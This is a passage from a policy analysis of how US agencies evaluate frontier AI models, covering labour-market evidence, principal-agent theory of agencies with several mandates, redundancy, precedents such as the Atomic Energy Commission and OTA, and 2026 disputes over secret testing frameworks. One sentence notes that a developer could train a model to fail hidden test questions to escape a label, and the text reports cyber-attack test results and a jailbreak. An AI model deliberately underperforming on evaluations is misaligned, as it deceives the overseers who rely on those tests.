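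The researchers included only projects that could be done on a computer and left out work that required talking to clients or working in a team, so the projects do not represent all jobs. For example, they omit much of the work of a claims clerk who spends half the day calming angry policyholders. The index therefore measures how much of one kind of work an AI system can take over, but provides little evidence of how many people an employer will keep.

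### Why task success does not by itself predict job losses

Suppose a design firm's projects each take a person 10 hours. The firm tries AI on every project, spends 2 hours checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. If AI succeeds on 2.5 per cent of projects, the average project takes 2 + 0.975 × 10 = 11.75 hours, longer than without AI. If it succeeds on 41.3 per cent, the average is 2 + 0.587 × 10 = 7.87 hours, which is about 21 per cent less labour than without AI and roughly half the saving a reader might infer from the success rate.

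Whether the firm then dismisses anyone depends on demand. If it cuts its prices and wins 27 per cent more projects, its designers will work as many hours as before. An insurer is less likely to have extra work for its claims clerks, because cheaper processing does not cause more accidents. An AI system with the same test score in both trades could therefore lead to growth in one and redundancies in the other.

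Jobs can also change before a model is good enough to replace anyone. A manager who expects better AI next year may leave a junior post empty today. Other employers may wait years to adopt AI because of old computer systems, legal liability or customers who insist on speaking to a person. Researchers have to study employers and workers to find out which is happening.

### What employment records show so far

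*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After the spread of generative AI, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study compares jobs within the same firms, which makes a general downturn at technology companies a less likely explanation but does not rule out every other cause.

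In Denmark, by contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on pay or hours two years after chatbots became popular, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on their pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. Yale University's Budget Lab likewise reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had shown no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT.

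The findings conflict less than they appear to. Employers can hire fewer beginners without dismissing existing staff, and a large change for a small group of young people may barely move a national average. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory, reported a similar pattern, with no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers but tentative signs of slower hiring of young people. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but the unemployment result agrees with independent work.

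These studies all describe employers' responses to models that were far weaker than those of late 2026. They cannot show whether the jump from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent will lead to layoffs, or trace an effect to one developer when firms use several models. Employment statistics arrive much too late for a government that has to decide whether Northlight may release a model next week, but they are still the only way to find out whether the government's predictions about jobs were right.

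### Which method answers which question

The methods differ most in when officials can use them and in whose data they need.

| Method | What it studies | When it can be done | Data it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test, including cyber ranges | What a model can do on set tasks | Before release | The model and tasks with checkable results | How often people will use the ability, or how well real defences will work |
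| Uplift study | How much AI changes people's performance | Before or after release, usually over weeks or months | Participants and a comparison group without AI | Effects on a whole population |
| Test with changed names or known faces | Whether software treats or identifies groups differently | Before release or during use | The software and suitable test cases | What happens to people in a particular organisation |
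| Disparity audit of real decisions | Outcomes for different groups | After use begins | Records of decisions and people's group membership | Why the outcomes differ, or whether they are unlawful |
| Remote Labor Index | Whether AI can complete paid projects | Before release | Projects, professionals' work and human judges | Hiring, pay or job losses |
| Employment study | Changes in jobs, pay and hours | Months or years after adoption | Payroll records, surveys and measures of exposure to AI | The effect of one particular model |

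Most of the methods that work before release need only the software and good test material. A single team could run a hacking test, a name-changing test and a set of claims-processing tasks on Northlight's model, using the same secure computers. The team would need advice from discrimination lawyers and people who know the insurance trade, or it might test for the wrong things. But copies of the model would be little help to the New York officials looking for missing audits or to the economists studying payrolls.

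### Shared standards for statistics and experiments

The domains can also share rules for interpreting results. In a list of open questions about measurement, NIST points out that some benchmark results omit error bars and that many evaluations lack a human baseline. Impact ratios also need error bars, as the example with ten applicants in each group shows. A human baseline matters in all three domains. For example, an AI tool that discriminates may still discriminate less than the managers it replaces.

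NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions outside it. The two can differ and require different calculations, as Executive Gov notes. In the Zero Energy case, twelve more runs on the same network would give a more precise estimate of performance on that network, but the institute would have to build more networks to better estimate performance on similar ones.

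The guidance recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their conclusions, and highlights generalised linear mixed models. These estimate how much a result depends on the AI model and how much on the difficulty of each question, and they can express uncertainty more precisely than a simple average. Statisticians could use the same kind of model to analyse data on applicants at several employers or workers at several firms. Hong and colleagues used a related approach to combine results from people of different ability on tasks of different difficulty.

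Standards for experiments also apply across the domains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Its five principles cover whether the numbers support the conclusion, whether AI caused the difference, whether the task measures what the researchers intended, whether the result would hold elsewhere, and whether others can check and repeat the work. The laboratory trial provides good evidence of cause because the researchers assigned people at random, but its results may not hold for skilled attackers.

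A practical difficulty is that AI models change during an experiment. Zhang and colleagues had to add a new model halfway through their study, although only 11 per cent of participants used it. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and recorded two remedies in development: standard libraries of tasks and testing systems that track versions. A labour department could use both to measure how much faster clerks work with each new model.

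Sharing the data itself is harder, because developers and employers are protective of their models and personnel files. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets researchers analyse data without taking possession of it. NIST expects the work to inform standards for measuring AI's effects, including "workforce or productivity uplift". If the software works well enough, an economist could compare a model's abilities with a payroll company's records while the developer and the payroll company kept their own data, but would still need to wait for employers to adopt the model.

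## What breadth does to an agency's attention, staff and money

One team could use the same secure computers to test a model for hacking ability, bias and skill at clerical work before its release. How well the team did all three would depend on how its director divided limited staff and time. Critics of broad programmes expect directors to favour whatever Congress can easily count. Others object to separate programmes because they expect agencies to duplicate one another's tests while no agency is responsible for some harms.

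### Why effort follows the measured result

Around 1990, Americans debated whether to base teachers' pay on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested in standardised exams. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model in which the opponents can be right even if the exams measure basic skills perfectly.

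In the model, a principal (here, Congress) wants work from an agent (the agency that runs the tests). The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The work is worth B(t) to the principal, who cannot see effort but does see signals of it, x = μ(t) + ε. Here μ(t) is the part of the signals that depends on effort, and ε is random error. The principal pays the agent

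w = αᵀx + β

where β is a fixed sum and α lists the reward for each signal. A cautious agent dislikes pay that depends on luck. The number r measures how cautious the agent is, and Σ describes the size of the errors and how they vary together. The best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

given that the agent will choose the efforts that maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The last term in the principal's sum is the cost of making the agent bear risk.

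Now suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only the first. The best reward for it is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the first and second tasks, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in measuring the first. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ measures how work on one task affects the difficulty of the other, and it is positive if it makes the other harder. The reward should be smaller when C₁₂ is larger and when the unmeasured task matters more.

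For example, two testers have ten working days a week between them. They spend t₁ days on hacking tests, which Congress can count, and t₂ days on effects on rights and work, which it cannot. Suppose their cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

The last two terms mean that the testers enjoy their work up to a point. With no reward, they stop when another day of either task would be a burden. This happens when t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 and t₂ + ½t₁ = 6, so they spend four days on each task. If Congress offers a reward of 3 for each day of hacking tests, the first equation becomes t₁ + ½t₂ = 9, and the testers spend eight days on hacking tests and two on everything else. They work ten days in total instead of eight, but spend half as long on rights and jobs.

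Each extra day of hacking tests takes half a day away from the other work. With these numbers and no measurement error, the formula reduces to α₁ = B₁ − ½B₂. If a day on rights and jobs is worth as much as a day of hacking tests, some reward for hacking tests is still worthwhile. If it is worth twice as much, the best reward is zero. If it is worth more than that, Congress should discourage hacking tests, which are the work it can count.

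Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who can switch effort freely between tasks, one of which is essential but impossible to measure. If the measured task earns any reward, the agent stops working on the other, so a fixed wage is best. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder who wanted the bonus would have less reason to be courteous or careful about details.

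One remedy that follows from the model is for an employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to offer strong rewards only to the first. A broad programme could do this with separate teams and budgets, provided the director's standing did not depend mainly on the results of the team with the easily measured tasks.

All three domains include some work that is easy to measure and some that is hard to measure. A bias test that changes names gives a clear figure in an afternoon, while nobody can count the attacks that a security test prevented. A broad programme might therefore cover all three domains with quick tests and neglect the slow follow-up studies in each. Work on one task can also help with another, in which case C₁₂ is negative. For instance, a test of whether a model can work unaided for days is useful to both security specialists and labour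 economists, so rewarding it draws less effort away from other tasks.

### Agencies with several goals

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this theory to the US government, where almost every agency has conflicting goals. The National Park Service must protect Yosemite from air pollution and also let millions of people drive there. The Food and Drug Administration must examine new drugs carefully but approve them quickly. Biber predicts that agencies will do too little about any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. Some observers have accused the Forest Service of putting timber ahead of its other goals.

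The prediction holds even if officials work hard, have not been won over by industry and sincerely share all of Congress's aims. They will still lean towards work they can prove they have done, because Congress decides their budgets and can summon them to unpleasant hearings. Biber concedes that these rewards and punishments are cruder than a company's bonuses. Using them also takes up time that legislators hoped to save by delegating the work.

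Biber doubts that many agencies will solve the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, though in theory they could. Some things are technically hard to measure, such as the number of animals in a rare and secretive species, and others depend on people's values. Agencies also recruit staff who believe in the main mission and have little interest in work that might interfere with it. The Energy Department would face this difficulty under S. 2938, since weapons scientists would probably see a study of claims clerks as a distraction.

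*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a 2018 study of a broad set of federal agencies, found that those with more programmes performed worse. The main problem arose when an agency had to both support and restrain the same people or companies, because its staff were unsure which task took priority. The result is a correlation, and Congress may give more programmes to agencies whose work is already difficult. Performance is also hard to score. Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulators with several roles, has used federal ratings of programmes from 2002 to 2008, but a regulator might earn a good rating for efficiently destroying an industry, according to a review for the Cato Institute.

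Adding domains may do less harm than critics fear if most of the harm comes from an agency having to take conflicting attitudes to the same companies. A programme that tests Northlight's model for hacking and for bias scrutinises Northlight in both cases. CAISI has a narrower mandate but a more serious conflict, because it also has to resist foreign rules that burden the developers it tests.

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to argue that one agency can sometimes handle conflicting goals better than two, because the work towards them needs coordination. Carrigan found that an agency can reduce confusion by keeping its teams apart, but then loses some of the benefit of having them in one agency. A broad AI programme would face this choice over its access to models. If the bias team never spoke to the security team, it might not learn that a safeguard against hacking had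 also made the model refuse harmless questions in some languages.

Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, models a legislature that sees only whether each of two tasks succeeds. If one agency has both tasks, the legislature can offer it a large reward for succeeding at both, so the agency risks losing the reward if it neglects either. This arrangement suits an agency that would otherwise do too little on both tasks. If the agency instead favours one task too much, it can move money there from a shared budget, and the legislature does better with two agencies and two budgets.

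S. 2938 would give Congress a reward of this kind, because the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators could say in advance that they would renew it only if it had produced useful results on security, rights and work. The threat not to renew would be weak, however, if security testing had become too valuable to lose.

### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in a 1969 article that begins with an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot lands safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought governments needed spare capacity too. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes the warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error.

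If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of serious problems and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a particular problem is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent. A third such reviewer would cut it to 0.8 per cent. Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's idea, gives the example of a car with two brake circuits, quoted by Farnam Street. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred.

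A second agency reduces the chance of missing a problem only if both agencies test for it. The NSA and CAISI might both test a model for hacking ability, which makes it less likely to go unnoticed. But neither tests for bias against job applicants, so both will miss it, and adding more agencies would not help unless one of them tested for it.

Shared data weaken the protection further. Suppose both reviewers use the same benchmark, and it cannot reveal 10 of every 100 serious problems. Each reviewer still misses 20 in total, those 10 plus 10 of the other 90. Both miss the first 10 and, by chance, about one of the rest (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1). Together they miss about 11 per cent, nearly three times as many as independent reviewers would.

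People may also work less hard if they know someone else will check. If each reviewer relaxes until it misses 45 per cent of problems, about 20 per cent will get past both (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20). The two reviewers the government pays for would then give no more protection than one diligent reviewer.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models this kind of behaviour by letting agencies choose their own policies and how hard to work. In the model, several agencies can be less effective than one if each relies on the others to do the work. Duplication helps most when the agencies' aims differ from those of the politicians who oversee them, and less if even one agency already wants roughly what the politicians want. It may be unnecessary if politicians can take the job away from an agency that performs badly.

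By Ting's reasoning, a second reviewer is most useful when the first has a reason to keep quiet. The NSA might want to keep a software flaw secret in order to exploit it, and CAISI might hesitate to embarrass an American company. Their motives differ, so each is a useful check on the other. To preserve this benefit, officials could have the two agencies use different test material and write down their findings before comparing them.

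Overlap between reviewers produces more false alarms, even when both work hard. If each independently raises the alarm about 10 per cent of safe models, at least one will do so for 19 per cent of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). That is tolerable if an alarm leads only to a conversation with the developer, but it would be a serious burden if either agency could block a release.

### Making separate agencies work together

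Congress often gives several agencies parts of the same job. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives the example of food safety, in which fifteen federal agencies have a role. The FDA sets standards for most food, while the Agriculture Department sets them for meat and poultry. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office criticised the system for inconsistent oversight and poor coordination.

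Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging the agencies usually works. Congressional committees, officials and interest groups all resist losing an agency they know. A merger may also turn disputes between agencies into disputes within one, as happened with drug investigations at the Department of Homeland Security. The government can also lose the benefits of competition and of having a second agency as a backup.

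Freeman and Rossi prefer to strengthen consultation between agencies. Their examples, from the least to the most demanding, suggest several options for AI evaluation.

| Form of cooperation | Existing example | Possible use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The lead agency may consult others | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may ask any agency about a pesticide | The host may ask the Labor Department which trades to test |
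| It must consult | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about major actions that could harm endangered species | The host must ask before choosing its tests |
| It must answer in public | The EPA publishes other departments' comments on its pesticide rules, with its replies | The host publishes the EEOC's requests for bias tests and explains any refusal |
| It must normally follow the advice | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can reject other agencies' advice on hydropower licences only if it conflicts with the law | The host runs the tests that the EEOC requests unless another legal duty prevents it |
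| It needs the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement for rules on coal-mining waste | The EEOC must approve the test plan |

Under the June 2026 order, the lead agencies can reject the Commerce Department's advice on the benchmark without explaining why. Requiring them to reply publicly would work well for tests of bias or clerical work, where a reply would almost never reveal secrets, but for hacking tests it sometimes would. Requiring agreement would be risky in a programme with a 30-day window, because an agency could block a test just by responding slowly.

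Biber describes the same range, from agencies that lobby one another to agencies that regulate one another. Giving the second agency more power makes the first more likely to take the neglected goal seriously, but it also makes disputes and lawsuits more likely. Even a right to comment can help, because the second agency may have better ways to measure the goal and can show Congress what the first has left out.

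Agencies can also sign a memorandum of understanding, as CAISI did with the General Services Administration. These documents assign tasks and set procedures, and some commit staff and money. In a 1954 memorandum, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would act against a company over a prescription drug advertisement. Agencies can write such agreements quickly, but courts generally cannot enforce them. Freeman and Rossi found no single government database of them.

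### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. New reactors were visible achievements, while safety and environmental protection were harder to demonstrate and could slow construction. In 1971 a federal court told the commission that the law "compelled" it to take environmental values into account. Critics also accused it of leniency on reactor safety.

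Congress passed a law in 1974 to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency took over research and weapons. The split ended the formal conflict between the two roles, but many of the regulators had come from the old commission. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

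This case supports the worry about the Energy Department's conflict of interest, but it is a weaker argument against covering several domains, because nobody objected that the commission studied too many kinds of harm. The department would also lack the commission's licensing power, so it would have fewer chances to favour the industry, although it could still play down a bad result.

### The Department of Homeland Security

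After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved dozens of agencies or parts of agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. Many brought duties unrelated to terrorism. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that President George W. Bush's plan gave these agencies new security work without enough new money, so they had to take resources from their older duties. It suggests that the shortfall was partly deliberate, because weakening some of those duties suited the president's domestic policy.

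The Coast Guard, the largest agency in the new Department of Homeland Security, also rescued sailors, enforced fishing rules and protected the sea from pollution. Some legislators from both parties had tried to keep it out of the department to protect its environmental and safety work, according to Cuellar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*. They failed, but Congress wrote into the 2002 law that the Coast Guard's non-security missions should continue without significant reduction.

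GAO found that by the 2003 fiscal year, the Coast Guard's boats, ships and aircraft were spending fewer hours than before the September 11 attacks on every mission outside homeland security except ice operations. Across all the missions that lost hours, the falls ranged from 2 to 44 per cent.

However, the merger alone does not explain the decline in the Coast Guard's older missions. GAO's 2003 report *Coast Guard* shows that work on fisheries and drugs fell sharply soon after the attacks, well before the agency changed departments. The emergency itself probably did more than the reorganisation, although the new department's budget then made it hard for the older missions to recover. The evidence about President Bush's motives is less direct than the evidence about hours at sea.

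The pattern has since recurred. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard concentrated on intercepting migrants from August 2022, and that this affected its other missions. An agency with several duties and a fixed fleet tends to send its ships to the latest crisis.

This case comes closest of the three to the fear about S. 2938. If AI agents shut down a hospital's computers, an energy secretary would have good reason to move money from studies of hiring to tests of hacking, and few people would object at the time. Staff would be harder to move than ships, because a labour economist cannot become a hacking expert in a week. That would protect the economist's work until the next budget. The record of hours also suggests an inexpensive safeguard. Congress could require the programme to publish how many staff days it spends on each domain, which would reveal neglect without disclosing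 any test results.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to advise it, is a more encouraging precedent for breadth. In the 1980s it published reports on missile defence, on electronic surveillance and civil liberties, and on how factory automation affected jobs. It had no power to regulate and only around 200 staff at its largest, yet it covered all three domains and produced about 750 reports in all.

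OTA managed this partly by relying on outside experts instead of employing one for every subject. A small team ran each study with help from contractors and an advisory panel whose members changed with the subject. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. A broad AI programme could copy much of this, for example by bringing in discrimination lawyers for one study and payroll experts for the next.

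Major OTA reports produced this way often took more than a year, which is reasonable for a study of automation but too slow for deciding what to do about a model due for release next month. OTA also published most of its work, whereas the tests under S. 2938 would be classified. Temporary advisers are much harder to use if each needs a security clearance.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting spending. The office cost only about $22 million a year, but critics called it slow and said other bodies could do the same work. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on missile defence. It had few defenders outside Congress, since no company needed its approval and no one received benefits from it. An evaluation programme that only gives advice would be similarly vulnerable to cuts, however good its reports.

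### What the evaluation bodies have to spend

AI evaluation bodies differ greatly in size, but their budgets and outputs are not directly comparable. CISA, for example, spends most of its money on defending networks.

| Body | Money | People | Evaluation work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 to set up its predecessor | A small staff, with help from more than ten agencies | More than 40 evaluations by June 2026 |
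| UK AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 30 advanced models tested by the end of 2025 |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, with 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026 | No known Article 92 evaluation completed by early December 2026 |
| CISA | About $3 billion a year in 2025 | More than 3,000 at the start of 2025, before it lost about a third | Helps develop the classified cyber benchmark |

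If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. Dividing them equally among three domains would give each domain 11, which is hardly enough to cover biology, chemistry and hacking within security alone. Money is evidently not the only reason for a narrow mandate, because UK AISI could more easily afford to broaden its work, yet its ministers explicitly ruled out work on bias.

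The number of evaluations is a poor measure of any of these bodies' work. UK AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, while a team can run an existing automated benchmark in a few days. If Congress rewarded CAISI for the number of models it tested, CAISI would have a reason to run more benchmarks and build fewer ranges, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

CISA shows that an agency can be overstretched even when all its work is in security. According to Horizon, the June order requires CISA to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems, give those agencies AI-based defensive tools, and help states and infrastructure operators get such tools. It must do this alongside its work on the benchmark, and with a smaller staff. Officials who have to choose between responding to an attack in progress and improving a test for next year's models will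 usually respond to the attack.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises at nearly every stage, has only a few dozen staff and lost some of its AI specialists in mid-2026. The administration has begun to look for more people. The June order expands cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for limited periods, and NSPM-11 creates a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. Congress could create a similar reserve of economists and specialists in discrimination, who would need clearance only if they worked with secret material.

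### One team with thirty days

Suppose Northlight gives the government access to a new model from 1 September to 1 October, about 20 working days. The programme has 14 testers, so it has 280 person-days. Setting up secure access, learning how the model works and writing the report take 40 of them. The other 240 are enough for six tests of 40 person-days each.

If the model has one serious problem in each domain, and each test has an even chance of finding the problem in its own domain, two tests will both find nothing a quarter of the time, and six will all find nothing about 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). The last row of the table divides the same 14 people among three agencies, each of which must spend 40 person-days arranging its own access and writing its own report. That leaves 160 person-days, enough for four tests.

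| Arrangement | Tests of security, rights and work | Chance of missing the security problem | Chance of missing the rights problem | Chance of missing the work problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security programme | 6, 0, 0 | 1.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Broad programme, divided equally | 2, 2, 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Broad programme, mostly security | 4, 1, 1 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| Three separate programmes | 2, 1, 1 | 25% | 50% | 50% |

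The equal division finds the most problems, but it is about sixteen times as likely as the security programme to miss the security problem. On these figures, the security programme is better than the equal division only if missing the security problem would do more than 3.2 times as much harm as missing both of the others. It is better than the programme with four security tests only if missing the security problem would do more than about 11 times as much harm, because the fifth and sixth security tests add so little.

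A ratio above 11 is plausible for a model that might help someone cause an epidemic, but much less plausible for one whose worst ability is breaking into poorly defended websites. The ratio falls from about 11 to about 4 if the programme's hacking experts run the tests on rights and jobs themselves and have only a 20 per cent chance of finding each problem. If the six security tests all rely on similar methods, the last two add even less than the table shows.

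The programme could avoid the trade-off by adding four people with the right skills. They would supply another 80 person-days, enough to run one test of rights and one of work without dropping any of the six security tests. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million a year, which is 12 per cent of a $10 million budget but less than 0.1 per cent of CISA's.

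## Who gets access to the models and who sees the results?

If four extra specialists discovered that Northlight's model marks down applicants from one ethnic group, a classified report would do little for the applicants, who need evidence they can show to the EEOC or a court. Unions and legislators need published figures to argue about jobs. Security testers, however, worry about publishing too much, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital's computers would help the next attacker. In 2026, the Trump administration responded to these competing needs mostly by publishing less.

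### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on cyber testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials who gave the instruction. Officials were increasingly worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort", which did not explain why the reports had to stop.

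Fear of misuse is a good reason to leave exploit code or laboratory instructions out of published results. It is a weaker reason to withhold overall scores, because an attacker can learn from them roughly which model is best but not how to carry out an attack.

On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not ask for secret material. His office made the request public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither official appears to have answered publicly.

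CAISI was publishing results again within a month, but on a Chinese model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack on a simulated company, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run any code it chose, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

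The text of the assessment names the Chinese models but describes the American ones only as a group. It covers only hacking, whereas CAISI's earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking, according to NIST, also covered software engineering, science and mathematics. The narrower scope may have an innocent explanation, since the assessment was preliminary and the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited the tests. CAISI published its draft guide to uplift studies in November, so it was still able to publish its methods.

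By early December, CAISI had apparently not published an evaluation devoted to an American model since the halt. Its predecessor and the British institute published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so voluntary agreements do not rule out public reports on American models.

Publishing results only on foreign models can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose a centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious fault in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public will learn of four faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones. A business choosing between them might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the American models were safer.

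### The framework that the White House kept private

The June order makes the NSA's cyber benchmark secret but does not specify whether the voluntary testing framework should be public. In early August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and unclassified but, according to The Next Web, added that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, so even allied governments could not tell whether they might qualify for early access to models.

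According to Mitchell, the administration's defenders justified the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document would probably change as the technology did. A columnist for Semafor suggested instead that officials had little to hide because they were still working out how to test the models, much as people were still learning about aircraft in the 1920s. But outsiders can be most useful when a method is unfinished, which is why NIST asks for comments on its drafts.

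Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that secrecy defeats the purpose of evaluation, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If a hospital's AI system fails, for example, the hospital needs to know whether the model or its own staff's setup was at fault. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

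On 9 September, Brad Carson's campaign group ARI and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

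Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. The science adviser's office soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) showed that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

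Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
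| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the law on sharing cyber information, and companies' confidential business information |

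The case for withholding the messages is the most convincing, because they identify companies' customers. The national security claim for the framework is harder to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. That exemption applies only to classified information, so either officials had since classified all or part of the framework, or they had claimed an exemption that did not apply. They also said they could not separately release even one sentence of its seven pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

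The message dates in the index show that officials were clearing partners for early access to models more than a month before they finished the framework.

### Results that a developer cannot contest

Koopman complained in Breaking Defense that developers cannot contest the NSA's benchmark. The agency has a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to fail them and so avoid the label. But testers make mistakes, as UK AISI did when setting up its Zero Energy test. If the NSA made a similar error, a developer that saw neither the test nor the detailed results would be unlikely to spot it.

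The harm from hidden standards became clear on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours. The government did not disclose its security concern at the time, and people later described it as a narrow jailbreak. Commerce acted under export-control law, not the June order, but customers had no more warning than a secret benchmark would have given them. It lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

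The five senators who wrote to the administration in August argued that such surprises could push customers towards Chinese models. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), asked whether companies would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a deadline for decisions. The NSA could offer all of these without revealing its test questions. For example, it could tell Northlight which kinds of task its model had completed and let the company's engineers check the setup.

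The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that, without public criteria for trusted partners, the administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. The example is hypothetical, and the paper offers no evidence that anything similar has happened. However, outsiders could not rule it out, because the government has withheld the partners' names and has not published criteria for choosing them. The paper recommends that Congress require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court.

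### Testers that also want the models

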